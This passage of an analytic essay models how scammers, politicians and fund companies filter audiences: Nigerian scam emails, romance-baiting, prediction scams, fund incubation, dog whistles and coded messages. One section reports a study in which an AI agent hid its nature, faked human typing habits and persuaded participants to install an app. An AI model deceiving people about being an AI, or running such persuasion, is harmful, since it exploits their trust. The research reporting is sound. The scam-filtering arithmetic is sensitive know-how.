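In the advance-fee scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune that he needs help to move abroad. People who agree to help then have to pay fees, and the fortune never arrives. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why these emails are so easy to recognise, when the scammers could presumably claim to live anywhere. On a website that collects the emails, 51% mention Nigeria and another 34% mention other West African countries. By 2011, Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria".

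Herley's explanation is that the email takes almost no effort to send, but each person who replies needs many further emails and sometimes phone calls. If they become suspicious and drop out before paying, the scammer has wasted his time. He may therefore prefer an email that puts these people off at the start, even if it also puts off some who would have paid.

Let *d* be the share of people who are *viable*, meaning that they would eventually pay if the scammer pursued them. He makes a net gain of *G* from each viable person he pursues and loses *C* on each of the others. If he pursues everybody, he makes a profit only if

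*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people are viable, for example, the gain from a victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. Now suppose that a share *r* of viable people and a share *f* of everybody else reply to his email, and that he pursues all of them. His profit per person emailed is

*d* × *r* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*

Suppose he emails a million people, of whom 100 are viable. He makes $2,000 from each victim and loses $20 on each failed conversation. The table compares four emails. The reply rates all lie on one of Herley's curves, but the descriptions and dollar amounts are only illustrative.

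| Opening email | Viable people who reply | Others who reply | Viable share of replies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very plausible | 82 | 182,000 | 0.04% | −$3.5 million |
| Fairly plausible | 34 | 13,000 | 0.3% | −$192,000 |
| Far-fetched | 5.2 | 290 | 1.8% | $4,600 |
| Absurd | 0.2 | 1 | 14% | $360 |

The two plausible emails reach the most victims but lose money. To make a profit, the scammer needs more than 20/2,020, or about 1%, of those who reply to be viable, and only the last two emails do this. The absurd email has the highest share of viable repliers, but hardly anybody answers it.

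To find the best wording, imagine making the far-fetched email slightly more believable. More viable people reply, and so do more of the others. The change is worthwhile as long as

increase in *r* / increase in *f* > (1 − *d*)/*d* × *C*/*G*

The example has 9,999 other people for each viable one, and each costs a hundredth of what a victim brings in, so the right-hand side is about 100. A change that persuades another 1% of viable people to reply is worth making only if it attracts less than 0.01% of everybody else.

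Herley presents this as a condition on a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which engineers use to describe detectors, such as a radar operator who must tell aircraft from noise. Here the curve plots *r* against *f* for each degree of selectiveness. It gets flatter towards the right because the scammer starts with the most promising people and adds less promising ones as he becomes less selective. He should stop where the slope equals (1 − *d*)/*d* × *C*/*G*. In the example, he reaches this point with the far-fetched email.

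Mentioning Nigeria separates naive receivers from the rest of the audience, but it doesn't make the email more persuasive to anyone. The scammer can then say whatever works on the naive receivers without worrying about what a sceptical reader would think.

### When victims are rare

Herley writes that a tenfold fall in the share of viable people can reduce the number of victims a thousandfold. The scammer has fewer viable people to find and also has to be more selective, so he pursues a smaller share of them.

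The size of the effect depends on the share of people who are viable before the fall. Suppose that a victim is worth nine times what the scammer loses on a failed attempt, and that he can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time when shown one of each. If 10% of people are viable, he should pursue 82% of those viable people, so 8.2% of the population become victims. If the viable share falls to 1%, he should pursue only 34% of them, and the number of victims falls by a factor of 24, to 0.34% of the population.

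The thousandfold fall in victims occurs when the viable share drops from one in 100,000 to one in a million and the gain is 100 times the cost. In a population of 200 million, that takes the number of victims from about four to almost none. The claim is correct, but it describes a scam that was already barely worth running. A more discerning scammer is also affected less. With 95% accuracy and a gain of 20 times the cost, three successive tenfold drops in the viable share, from one in 100 to one in 100,000, cut the number of victims by factors of about 23, 46 and 107.

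Herley also shows that several small groups of potential victims are worth less to a scammer than one large group. Suppose that one scam would let the scammer pursue 34% of viable people. If he instead needed 20 different scams, each of which worked on a twentieth of those people, he would pursue only 2% of them in total and end up with about a seventeenth as many victims.

A real scammer doesn't know these numbers and has to learn them by trial and error. To learn which people are viable, he has to find many of them, which is hard when they are rare. He may also run out of money before he finds enough. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, he has a 37% chance of finding no victim in his first 1,000 attempts, and if each attempt costs $20, he would then have lost $20,000. Herley therefore expects scammers to be even more selective than the formula implies.

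### Is this why they mention Nigeria?

The model shows that an implausible email can be profitable, but not that scammers choose it for that reason. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley knows how many emails mention Nigeria, but not how often they succeed or how much money they bring in. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigeria emails and rarely succeed, while a few emails about other countries make most of the money.

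The same post offers simpler reasons for mentioning Nigeria. A scammer who lives there may have accomplices he trusts and officials he can bribe, and could arrange a convincing meeting in a government office if a victim visited. He would find this harder in Romania. New scammers may also copy the emails of successful friends and relatives without thinking about who will reply. The post suggests looking for scammers who live elsewhere and pretend to be Nigerian, since pretending makes the scam harder to run. But it also lists other possible motives for them, such as Nigeria's reputation for oil wealth and corruption.

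In a blog post that borrows Herley's title, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, the security consultant Davi Ottenheimer disputes that the victims are gullible. He and his mother Harriet, an anthropologist, spent seven years collecting and analysing these emails. They report that victims have mainly been well-educated Westerners, including professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. These people are used to handling risk successfully and trust their own judgement over warnings from friends or banks. Some are not wealthy themselves but have access to other people's money.

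This is a good objection to Herley's description of the ideal victim as one of the "most gullible". It doesn't affect his formula, in which a viable person is anyone who would eventually pay. A confident banker who would send money to Nigeria is as viable as a naive pensioner. But the objection matters for prevention, because a banker who thinks only fools fall for such scams may ignore a warning aimed at fools.

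Ottenheimer also explains the mention of Nigeria differently. He thinks it triggers a bias in some readers, who have an unrealistic picture of Africa and drop their usual defences. If he is right, an email that left out Nigeria would lose victims. Herley expects it to gain them, since he says a less outlandish email would "almost certainly" draw more replies from viable people, but make less profit. Somebody could test this by comparing two emails that differ only in whether they mention Nigeria. The test would have to measure profit as well as replies, because Herley's claim is about profit. His paper does not contain such a test.

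### Scams that start plausibly

Many recent scams begin plausibly. In *romance-baiting*, a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside these operations, which often run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and most of these workers had been trafficked. The scammers often made contact by pretending to have texted a wrong number, a mistake anybody could make.

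Operators select targets after making contact. One worker described having to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, so the team could decide whether to continue. Operators drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money.

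These scammers seem to care about wasted effort as much as Herley's do, but they filter people by asking questions. This can make a plausible opening profitable. The fairly plausible email in the table lost $192,000. Suppose that a brief exchange with each person who replied, costing $1, would screen out 99% of the non-viable people but also a fifth of the viable ones. The scammer would spend $13,000 on these exchanges and $2,600 on the 130 non-viable people who still got through, and would gain $54,400 from 27 victims. His profit would be about $39,000, compared with $4,600 from the far-fetched email.

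So the success of plausible scams is consistent with the formula, but it suggests that the Nigerian email is one of several ways to filter an audience, and not always the best.

### When conversation becomes cheap

If software can hold the conversation, a scammer has less reason to discourage replies. If the cost of a failed conversation in the example fell from $20 to 20 cents, the far-fetched email would earn $10,300 and the very plausible one $127,000. The scammer should then switch to the plausible email, which would raise the number of victims from 5 to 82 by including people who previously weren't worth the trouble.

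Scammers already use language models, though mostly to help human workers. Gressel and colleagues began asking about this in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. A few operations were also testing whether one worker could use it to talk to more victims at once. Nobody reported that software had completely taken over building trust. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to language models.

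To find out whether software could do the job, Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment with 22 people. For a week, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, supposedly for a study of online relationships. One partner was human, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and instructed to hide that it was an AI. The agent made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the agent more.

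This is a small sample, and 10 of the 32 people who started the study dropped out. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice and face violence if he fails. The two partners also recommended different apps. The experiment shows that an agent can keep up a friendship for a week with people who aren't expecting an agent, and that some of them will then do as it asks, but not that they would have handed over their savings. The messages in romance-baiting conversations are mostly friendly, and three popular safety filters flagged none of the conversations that Gressel and colleagues ran through them.

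American consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $12 billion the year before, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026). These totals cover every kind of fraud, so they can't show how much automation has contributed.

### Giving scammers false hope

Herley's model also suggests that fake replies are a defence against scams. A reply to a scam email is cheap talk, so the scammer cannot tell whether the person replying will pay. *Scambaiters* exploit this by pretending to be interested and wasting his time. In the example with the far-fetched email, about 230 fake replies would wipe out the scammer's profit. If each conversation cost him only 20 cents and he used the very plausible email, it would take about 640,000 of them.

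Scambaiters can automate their conversations too. Satyam and colleagues simulated what happens when both sides do so. Their baiting agents try to keep the scammer talking until he reveals the bank account he uses to collect money, so that somebody can report it. The scammer knows at the start what share of his contacts are agents. After each message, he uses Bayes' rule to update his belief that he is talking to a real victim, then decides whether to carry on.

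He abandons fewer than 1% of conversations when this share is 5%, and 78% when it is 80%. On average, he starts to lose money when somewhere between 55% and 60% of his contacts are agents. That threshold is high compared with Herley's suggestion that a few false leads could ruin a scam, but the two models make different assumptions. In Herley's model, hardly any of the people who might reply are viable, whereas in the simulation everybody who isn't an agent is a genuine victim, and about half of them pay.

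When each message costs the simulated scammer an eighth as much, he no longer abandons any conversations, and his average payoff rises from 29 to 40. But because he stays longer with everybody, the agents get his account details in 32% of their conversations instead of 22%.

These results come from a model rather than from real scams. The researchers based its structure on records of about 2,600 real conversations with scammers, but chose many of the numbers themselves, and they warn against reading the thresholds as forecasts. Agents would also have to make up more than half of a scammer's contacts, which would take far more coordination than a few enthusiasts can manage.

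### Six correct predictions

A person who would never answer a Nigerian scam email might still pay a stranger who had correctly predicted six football results in a row. The stranger can produce this record with just a long list of addresses, by sending different predictions to different people and writing again only to those who received correct ones.

A scammer emails 64,000 people about a match that cannot end in a draw. He tells half of them that the home team will win and the other half that it will lose. After the match, he writes again only to the 32,000 who got the right prediction, and splits them in the same way for the next match. He repeats this until, after the sixth match, 1,000 people are left. He then offers to sell a seventh prediction to these people, who have seen six correct predictions and no wrong ones.

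*Predictions about the prediction scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) describes a faster version. Email filters might block the sender before the sixth match, so he could put all six predictions into a single email. He sends each of the 64 possible combinations of results to 1,000 people. After the matches, one group has six correct predictions.

These people don't need to be gullible, and checking the predictions doesn't help them, because all six came true. In the reputation models, a sender's past lies could expose him. Here the sender has been wrong many times, but he has stopped writing to everyone who noticed.

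How much should a recipient believe? Suppose there are *S* skilled advisers, who are always right and write to *R* people each. There are also *F* scammers, who write to *Q* people each. After *k* predictions, all the skilled advisers' recipients have seen a perfect record, and so has a share 1/2*ᵏ* of the scammers' recipients. The odds that a perfect record comes from a skilled adviser are therefore

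(*S* × *R*) / (*F* × *Q*/2*ᵏ*)

If there are as many skilled advisers as scammers, and each skilled adviser has 100 recipients, the odds that a recipient has found a real expert after six predictions are 100 to 1,000, a chance of about 9%.

A scammer here writes to 640 times as many people as a skilled adviser does. Even if half of all advisers are skilled, the odds before the first match that an email came from a skilled one are only 1 to 640. Somebody who was guessing would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting six results right, so six correct predictions multiply these odds by 64, which brings them to 1 to 10. A recipient could easily assume that both kinds of adviser write to equally many people, and wrongly conclude that the odds are 64 to 1, a 98% chance that the adviser is skilled.

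Salcedo's formula for the mayoral candidate also gives a belief of 98% if the voters start at even odds and she needs to persuade only one in 64. That belief would be correct, because she writes to the same number of voters in both states and they all know how many there are. The scam's recipients don't know how many other people got a prediction. The scam is manipulation in the sense used here, since nobody would pay for the seventh prediction after seeing the whole mailing list.

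A longer record isn't necessarily better evidence. If the scammer starts with 64,000 people and makes ten predictions, only about 62 are left, and the odds improve to 1.6 to 1 in favour of skill. But if he starts with a little over a million, 1,000 are left after ten predictions and the odds are back to 1 to 10. To still have 1,000 people at the end, he has to double the starting list for each additional prediction, which is expensive by post but nearly free by email.

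Real experts also make mistakes. An adviser who is right 70% of the time has only a 12% chance of making six correct predictions in a row. This lowers the odds that someone with a perfect record is a real expert to about 1 in 85. Somebody whose tips have never failed is therefore more likely to be a scammer than somebody whose tips usually work.

### Tipsters who went to court

The prediction scam is a famous illustration, but there is little evidence that anyone has run it. In 2008, Pun and colleagues called it "conspicuous by its electronic absence" because they knew of no electronic version, though they expected one to appear. Courts have convicted tipsters who wrote to strangers, but the reports of those cases describe simpler methods than the prediction scam.

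In 1940, an Auckland court fined a 24-year-old Australian named Dennison £30 and ordered him to leave New Zealand. According to *Tipster*, an *Auckland Star* report digitised by Papers Past, he had sent out about 1,000 circulars a week offering, for £1, the name of a horse specially prepared to win. He promised a refund if it lost, but the police said he had never paid one. About 20 people replied each week, and the magistrate called them "mugs". The circular hinted that the race was fixed, which may have discouraged more careful readers, much as the Nigerian email does. Nothing in the report indicates that Dennison gave different horses to different people.

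Brighton and Hove News' *Two Brighton and Hove men jailed for betting fraud* (2013) describes a larger operation, in which the men sent hundreds of thousands of brochures for fake horse-racing investment schemes. There was evidence of such mailings as far back as 1999. The brochures guaranteed profits and quoted satisfied customers, most of whom were probably fictitious.

The prediction scam seems to be rare, perhaps because scammers can invent customers instead. A scammer willing to make up a record can do so in an afternoon, without waiting for six matches. Splitting the predictions is only worth the trouble with people who would check the record.

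### Mutual funds with a hidden past

Mutual fund companies can get the same effect without any outsider seeing a failure. In *incubation*, a company starts several funds privately with a small amount of its own money. After a few years, it opens some of them to the public and closes the others. An investor sees a fund with a genuine record of high returns, but not how many other funds the company tried.

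Suppose each fund has an even chance of beating the market in any given year. A particular fund then has a 1 in 8 chance of doing so three years running. But if a company starts ten such funds and their results are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one will. In Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, the finance professor Richard Evans describes a company that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, and its later results were mediocre.

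In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) measured how common this pattern is. From 1996 to 2005, the period studied, companies incubated nearly a quarter of new funds. During incubation, these funds beat other funds by 3.5%, after adjusting for risk. They attracted more money than other funds when they opened to the public, but their performance advantage then disappeared.

In *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds*, Gibson and Finke (2014) found a similar fall in a sample that included 389 incubated funds. Average returns after fees were about a third lower once the funds were public, while the average fund grew from $18 million to $89 million. Gibson and Finke also cite an earlier study by Ackermann and Loughran, in which incubator funds beat the market by 3.58 percentage points during incubation and trailed it by 4.23 points afterwards.

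Luck would explain why the funds lost their advantage, but not why they fell so far behind the market. Fees account for some of that gap. The early returns may also have come partly from conditions that ended when the funds opened to the public. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* notes that managers of incubated funds don't have to deal with investors moving money in and out, and *Star Creation* reports that some companies subsidise these funds until they open.

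Companies seem to choose which funds to open by their raw returns, which are what investors notice. Evans (2009), in *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, found that the funds companies opened had returned over 13% a year more than those they closed, but that the two groups did not differ significantly after adjusting for risk. A company that wants one spectacular record therefore has a reason to fill its incubator with risky funds. Gibson and Finke also found that investors put more money into funds whose returns included a few extreme gains.

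Companies can have reasons other than high returns to open a fund. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many incubated funds had done worse than others before companies released them. These funds tended to be relatively low-risk or to belong to categories that were attracting a lot of money. Companies also kept them in incubation longer, perhaps hoping that their results would improve.

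Unlike the prediction scam, incubation leaves a record of the failures. American companies have to keep the histories of closed funds in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which is where Evans found them. But according to *Star Creation*, the commission has allowed companies to advertise the record of a fund that they incubated after registering it, without telling investors how they selected it. An investor who wanted to know how many other funds had failed would have had to search the filings.

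## Public messages that only some can decode

A sender who can't write to people separately can still choose an audience by using words in public that mean more to some listeners than to others. Suppose a shopkeepers' association has used the slogan "a living high street" for years in its campaign to keep parking spaces. If a candidate for mayor says in a televised debate that she wants a living high street, shopkeepers hear a promise about parking and most cyclists hear a pleasantry. Because both groups heard the same statement, nobody can expose her by comparing separate messages.

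As president, George W. Bush routinely mentioned that he opposed the Dred Scott decision, an 1857 Supreme Court ruling that upheld slavery. Few listeners would have found this remarkable, but many evangelical conservatives saw the ruling as morally comparable to Roe v. Wade, which upheld the right to abortion in 1973, and took him to mean that he wanted Roe overturned. *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (van der Does, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of a *covert signal*, which its intended audience understands and others miss. A *dog whistle* is a political covert signal. The University of Washington's *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles* (2024) defines it as coded language politicians use to gain support from a particular group.

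### When a code pays

Divide the candidate's listeners into an *in-group*, who like what she really means, and an *out-group*, who don't. The in-group makes up a share *s* of the audience. She gains *g* from each in-group member who understands her and loses *c* with each out-group member who does. If she speaks openly, everybody understands. If she uses a code, a share *r* of the in-group and a share *q* of the out-group understand it, and the rest don't react. Her average payoff per listener is

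open message: *sg* − (1 − *s*)*c*  coded message: *srg* − (1 − *s*)*qc*

and zero if she says nothing. Suppose the in-group is 40% of the audience, *g* and *c* are both 1, and the code reaches 70% of the in-group and 10% of the out-group. The open message then brings her 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the coded one 0.28 − 0.06 = 0.22. The code loses her 30% of the goodwill but spares her 90% of the hostility.

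| In-group share | Open message | Coded message | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | −0.02 | Say nothing |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0.22 | Code |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.54 | Speak openly |

With these numbers, the code is the best choice when the in-group makes up between 12.5% and 75% of the audience. Above that range, the code hides the message from too many insiders, and below it, the few outsiders who understand the code outweigh the insiders.

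A code also stops paying when too many outsiders learn it. It beats silence only if

*r*/*q* > (1 − *s*)/*s* × *c*/*g*

For an in-group of 40%, the right-hand side is 1.5, so a code that reaches 70% of insiders is worth using until about 47% of outsiders understand it. The same condition, with replying in place of understanding, decided whether Herley's scammer made a profit. Outsiders do learn codes. Van der Does and colleagues mention "Let's go Brandon", an insult to Joe Biden that began as a covert signal and became an open one as more people learned it.

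These calculations assume that the shopkeepers believe what they decode, but a coded promise is still cheap talk. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a public promise was more credible because a second audience would react to a lie. Here the cyclists don't notice the coded promise, so they can't react if it is false.

### People who have to work together

*The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) presents the first formal model of covert signalling. Its senders want partners rather than votes, and they never lie about themselves. Two people chosen at random are similar with probability *s*, and similar people work together better. Each person first sends either an open or a covert signal. An open signal reaches a share *R* of the population and shows each listener whether the sender is similar to them. A covert signal reaches a smaller share, *r*, of similar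 people, and dissimilar people never notice it. Listeners then like the sender, dislike the sender or stay neutral. *Generous* listeners are neutral towards people whose signals they did not notice, while *churlish* listeners dislike them.

People then work in pairs. Sometimes they can choose their partners, so liking someone makes a pair more likely to form and disliking them makes it less likely. Each member of a similar pair then earns 1, and each member of a dissimilar pair earns nothing. At other times partners are assigned, as when a teacher pairs up students for a project. Everybody then starts with 1, but a person loses part of it if their partner dislikes them, and both lose more if the dislike is mutual. Imitation or inheritance spreads the ways of signalling and listening that earn more.

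When people can't choose partners, a sender mainly needs to avoid being disliked. Suppose 20% of people are similar to the sender, an open signal reaches 80% of everybody, and a covert one reaches 40% of similar people. If all listeners are generous, 64% of them dislike an open signaller and nobody dislikes a covert one. If all are churlish, 84% dislike the open signaller and 92% the covert one, because hardly anyone has noticed the covert signal. Covert signalling does better as long as the share of churlish listeners is below

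(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sr*/*R*)

which is 89% in this example. Churlishness gains a listener nothing here, since disliking a partner doesn't get rid of them and mutual dislike hurts both. Listeners therefore become generous, and covert signals take over.

Free choice of partners favours open signals, which reach more people and show them whom to avoid. Listeners then do best to avoid anybody they know nothing about. When people can sometimes choose their partners and sometimes can't, the outcome depends on how well they can sort themselves. In one of Smaldino and colleagues' examples, covert signalling takes over if each dislike reduces the odds of a pair forming by 10%, and open signalling takes over if it reduces them by 40%. Covert signalling also succeeds only if similar people are fairly rare and being disliked is harmful. If similar people are common, it fails even when being disliked is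 very harmful.

The model also requires that insiders often miss the code. If nearly all similar people noticed it, a listener who noticed no signal from someone could conclude that this person was different, and would do better to be churlish. A code that more insiders understand is always better for a single sender facing fixed attitudes, as in the candidate's calculation, but it may not be once attitudes can adapt.

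Smaldino and colleagues suggest that jokes may be a much more common covert signal than dog whistles. Many jokes rely on unstated knowledge that the listener needs to get the joke and the speaker needs to make it. Such a joke is therefore some evidence that the speaker belongs to the group that shares this knowledge. The evidence is weaker when the speaker is a politician, because politicians can hire people to write their jokes.

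*Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations* (Smaldino and Turner, 2020) extends the argument to "invisible" minorities, whose members rarely meet each other by chance. Smaldino and Turner expect covert signals to be more common among them. Under the payoff condition above, if 3% of people belong to a minority and the benefit of a success equals the harm of an exposure, insiders must be 32 times as likely as outsiders to understand the code. A code that 70% of members recognise would then fail if more than about 2% of other people knew it. If exposure could make somebody lose their job, the limit would be lower.

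### Coded tweets before an election

Covert signals are hard to study because a researcher who isn't an insider may miss them. Van der Does and colleagues addressed this problem by asking people from different political groups to read the same tweets. They collected 5,215 tweets from politically engaged American accounts in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Nearly 2,000 raters, from the far left to the far right, guessed each author's politics and said how negatively they felt about the tweet. The researchers classed a tweet as covert if strong partisans on the author's side saw a political message in it and moderates found it neutral.

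Next, 481 people chose tweets to show to an audience of ten. Each participant saw 40 tweets from their own side, roughly half of them covert, and knew how many of the ten belonged to the out-group. Participants earned a cent for each listener who liked most of their tweets and lost half a cent or a full cent for each who disliked most of them. The likes and dislikes came from ratings participants had given earlier.

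When the number of listeners from the opposing political side rose from one to nine, participants chose about 0.73 more covert tweets per round, controlling for the total number they shared. They also shared about five fewer tweets in total, mostly by dropping open ones. They did not shift to covert tweets in this way when the out-group consisted of more moderate or more radical people from their own side. Doubling the cost of a dislike also made no significant difference, but it changed the possible payout by only 20 cents.

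These codes leaked to the out-group much more than the candidate's did. Van der Does and colleagues estimated that about 80% of listeners reacted to open tweets, while about 60% of the in-group and 50% of the out-group reacted to covert ones. If the in-group is 40% of the audience and the stakes are equal, the payoff formula gives −0.06 for a covert tweet and −0.16 for an open one, so silence is better than either. Van der Does and colleagues suggest that people facing a hostile audience may prefer to say less, and that future models should include this option.

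The experiment shows that people switch to coded messages when their audience is hostile and money depends on it. It doesn't show that the original authors meant their tweets as codes. The researchers also couldn't tell whether participants wanted to express their politics or only to earn the bonus.

### Hinting at a bribe

A speaker can face the same problem with only one listener. A police officer stops a driver who has run a red light. The driver would like to pay a bribe to avoid the ticket, but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, use this case to explain why people hint. The driver can say nothing, make an open offer of $50, or remark that maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here. Suppose a ticket costs $200 and an arrest for bribery $2,000:

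| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost if half are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Makes an open offer | $50 | $2,000 | $1,025 |
| Hints | $50 | $200 | $125 |

An open offer beats silence only if fewer than about 8% of officers are honest. The hint beats both, since a corrupt officer accepts it and an honest one just writes the ticket.

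This works only if the two kinds of officer respond differently to the same words. If both were equally likely to act on any given remark, a vaguer remark would reduce the chances of a deal and of an arrest in the same proportion. The driver would then do best either to offer a bribe outright or to say nothing. Pinker and colleagues argue that honest officers need a clearer offer before they act. Some innocent drivers make the same vague remarks, so an officer who makes an arrest over one risks a complaint of false arrest.

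The condition for a code applies here too, with corrupt officers as the in-group. A successful bribe saves the driver $150, and an arrest costs $1,800 more than the ticket would. If half of all officers are honest, corrupt officers must be at least 12 times as likely as honest ones to act on the hint. But *q* now has a different meaning, because an honest officer may understand the hint and still be unable to prove anything. A politician whose code has become known can use the same defence, that the words also have an innocent meaning.

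Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, describe a strategic speaker who wants deniability when unsure whether the listener is cooperative or hostile. *Communication and deniability* points out that no sentence spells out everything its speaker means, so speakers can in theory always deny what others inferred, but that some denials are far more credible than others.

People also hint when neither side has any real doubt about the meaning. In another of Pinker and colleagues' examples, Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings, and she declines. Both know he wanted sex, but Sally can still wonder whether Harry thinks she misunderstood, and Harry can wonder whether she thinks he missed her refusal. If he had asked directly, his request and her refusal would have been *common knowledge*, meaning that each would know of them, know that the other knew, and so on without end. They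 could then no longer behave as if he had never asked.

Something similar may protect a candidate who uses a dog whistle. Her message is public, but what she meant by it is not common knowledge. A cyclist who suspects that "a living high street" is about parking can't be sure that other cyclists suspect it too, which makes it harder for them to organise against her.

### Does a dog whistle deceive anybody?

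*White by Another Name?* reports four preregistered experiments, with 4,307 Christian American adults, on whether claims about bias against Christians can act as a racial dog whistle. In the first two, reading about anti-Christian bias led white Christians to perceive more bias against white people, but had no such effect on Black Christians. In the third, white Christians read about a politician concerned about anti-Christian bias. Compared with a control group, they thought this politician cared more about anti-white bias and was more willing to fight for white people. The University of Washington's account describes such talk as a more palatable way for politicians to signal allegiance to white people.

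These results show that listeners can hear a message about race in words about religion, but not that politicians who talk this way intend it. Some may simply be worried about Christians. A code can also develop without anyone inventing it. Bonikowski and Zhang argue in *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics* that attacks on elites have become a dog whistle because politicians so often combine them with ethnic nationalism that hearing the attacks now brings ethnic nationalism to mind.

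Philosophers disagree about what the speaker has done in such cases. Justin Khoo argued in 2017 that code words have no second meaning. On his account, a politician who criticises "inner city" crime tells everyone the same thing, which is only about inner cities, and listeners who already associate inner cities with Black Americans draw the racial conclusion themselves. This explains why denial is so easy, since the candidate for mayor can truthfully say that she never mentioned parking.

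Jennifer Saul (2018) distinguished two kinds of dog whistle. In the first, the speaker sends a message that the in-group consciously recognises and hides it from the out-group, as with Bush and Dred Scott. In the second, the speaker manipulates members of the in-group itself, by stirring up attitudes that they might reject if they noticed what was happening. Saul's main example is a 1988 television advert about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on temporary release. The advert never mentioned race, and she cites evidence that it lost much of its power after Jesse Jackson called it racist.

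If dog whistles of the second kind depend on going unnoticed, pointing them out should reliably weaken them. *Countering Implicit Appeals* (2015) tested this in two survey experiments on whether a candidate targeted by such an appeal could undo the damage by calling it "racial". The evidence was mixed, and offering a credible justification for the criticised behaviour worked more consistently. This counts against relying on exposure as a remedy, but it doesn't refute Saul, because voters may not have believed the accusation.

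Khoo's account makes it hard to accuse the candidate of lying, but Sobel's distinction allows that she may deceive people without lying. She chose the slogan because she expected shopkeepers to draw a conclusion that cyclists would miss. If cyclists vote for her but would not have done so had somebody explained the slogan, she has manipulated them in the sense used here. The shopkeepers have no grounds for complaint if she keeps the parking spaces.

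Robert Goodin and Michael Saward raised a different objection in 2005. They argued that a party that wins by dog-whistling can't claim a mandate for the policy it hinted at. This objection holds even if the candidate deceived nobody. If she wins with votes from shopkeepers who understood her message and cyclists who didn't, her victory doesn't show that most voters want to keep the parking spaces.

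### Codes that protect their users

In the 1970s, some gay men wore a handkerchief in a back pocket so that other gay men would recognise them. *Covert and overt political signaling online* (2022) notes that most other people were unlikely to know what it meant. Van der Does and colleagues also mention political dissidents, and a group of women in rural Texas who opposed Donald Trump and met secretly to discuss politics because they feared for their businesses or marriages. People also use coded signals when much less is at stake. *Subtle Signals* (2012) found that fashion insiders may prefer products whose markings most shoppers wouldn't notice, especially products people use to express who they are.

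The payoff formula is the same for the man with the handkerchief and the candidate for mayor, since each wants to reach an in-group without provoking an out-group. The two cases differ in what the out-group would do with the information. A cyclist who understood the slogan could vote for somebody who would build the bike lane, so the code deprives him of a decision he was entitled to make. A stranger who doesn't recognise the handkerchief loses nothing, and the reactions the wearer fears, such as violence or dismissal, would protect no legitimate interest of the stranger's.

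In Smaldino and colleagues' model, missing a code can help or harm a person. When two people have to work together, concealing their differences can spare both of them the harm caused by mutual dislike. When people can choose their partners, someone who picks a dissimilar partner because she missed the code earns nothing, and would have done better if she had understood it. A code used by a small minority can also be harmful. For example, members of a violent group may use one to find each other, and people who fail to recognise it lose a chance to protect themselves.

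## What changes when receivers compare, publish or prove messages

The candidate wins the mayoral election with private letters because no voter knows what she told the others. Voters could ask each other, or a law could make her publish every letter. Voters could also refuse to believe anything she doesn't prove. Each check stops some manipulation but can fail, and some checks can leave people knowing less than before.

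### Asking one other voter

When the state is 0, the candidate writes "1" to 51 voters and "0" to the other 50. Suppose each voter asks one other voter, picked at random, what their letter said, and gets a truthful answer. A voter with a "1" is asking one of 100 people, 50 of whom have a "0", so he has an even chance of hearing "0". If he does, he knows the state is 0, because in state 1 the candidate writes "1" to everybody. About half of the 51 voters she deceived change their minds. She needed all 51, so she almost certainly loses.

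The voters who happen to ask somebody else with a "1" become more confident. Their belief in state 1 rises from 0.569 to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.505 × 0.5) = 0.725

so comparing letters leaves fewer voters deceived, but makes those voters surer of themselves.

The schemes that change beliefs most are also the easiest to expose. A sender who needs to persuade only ten people out of 100 can make those ten believe almost anything, but each of them has a 91% chance of discovering the lie by asking one other person at random. If the job-seeker claims to be qualified in only one of 20 letters, all 19 other firms can contradict the claim.

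The candidate can protect herself by lying to more voters. If she lies to 80, about 63 of them will ask another deceived voter, and she wins more than 99.9% of the time. A voter who sees two matching "1"s is still 51.6% sure of state 1, which is just enough. But this works only if she has committed to stopping at 80. In the original scheme she gained nothing from a 52nd lie. Once voters compare letters, each extra lie adds a possible supporter and removes somebody who could contradict her, so she would rather lie to all 101, and voters who expect that will ignore her letters.

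### Comparing messages with friends

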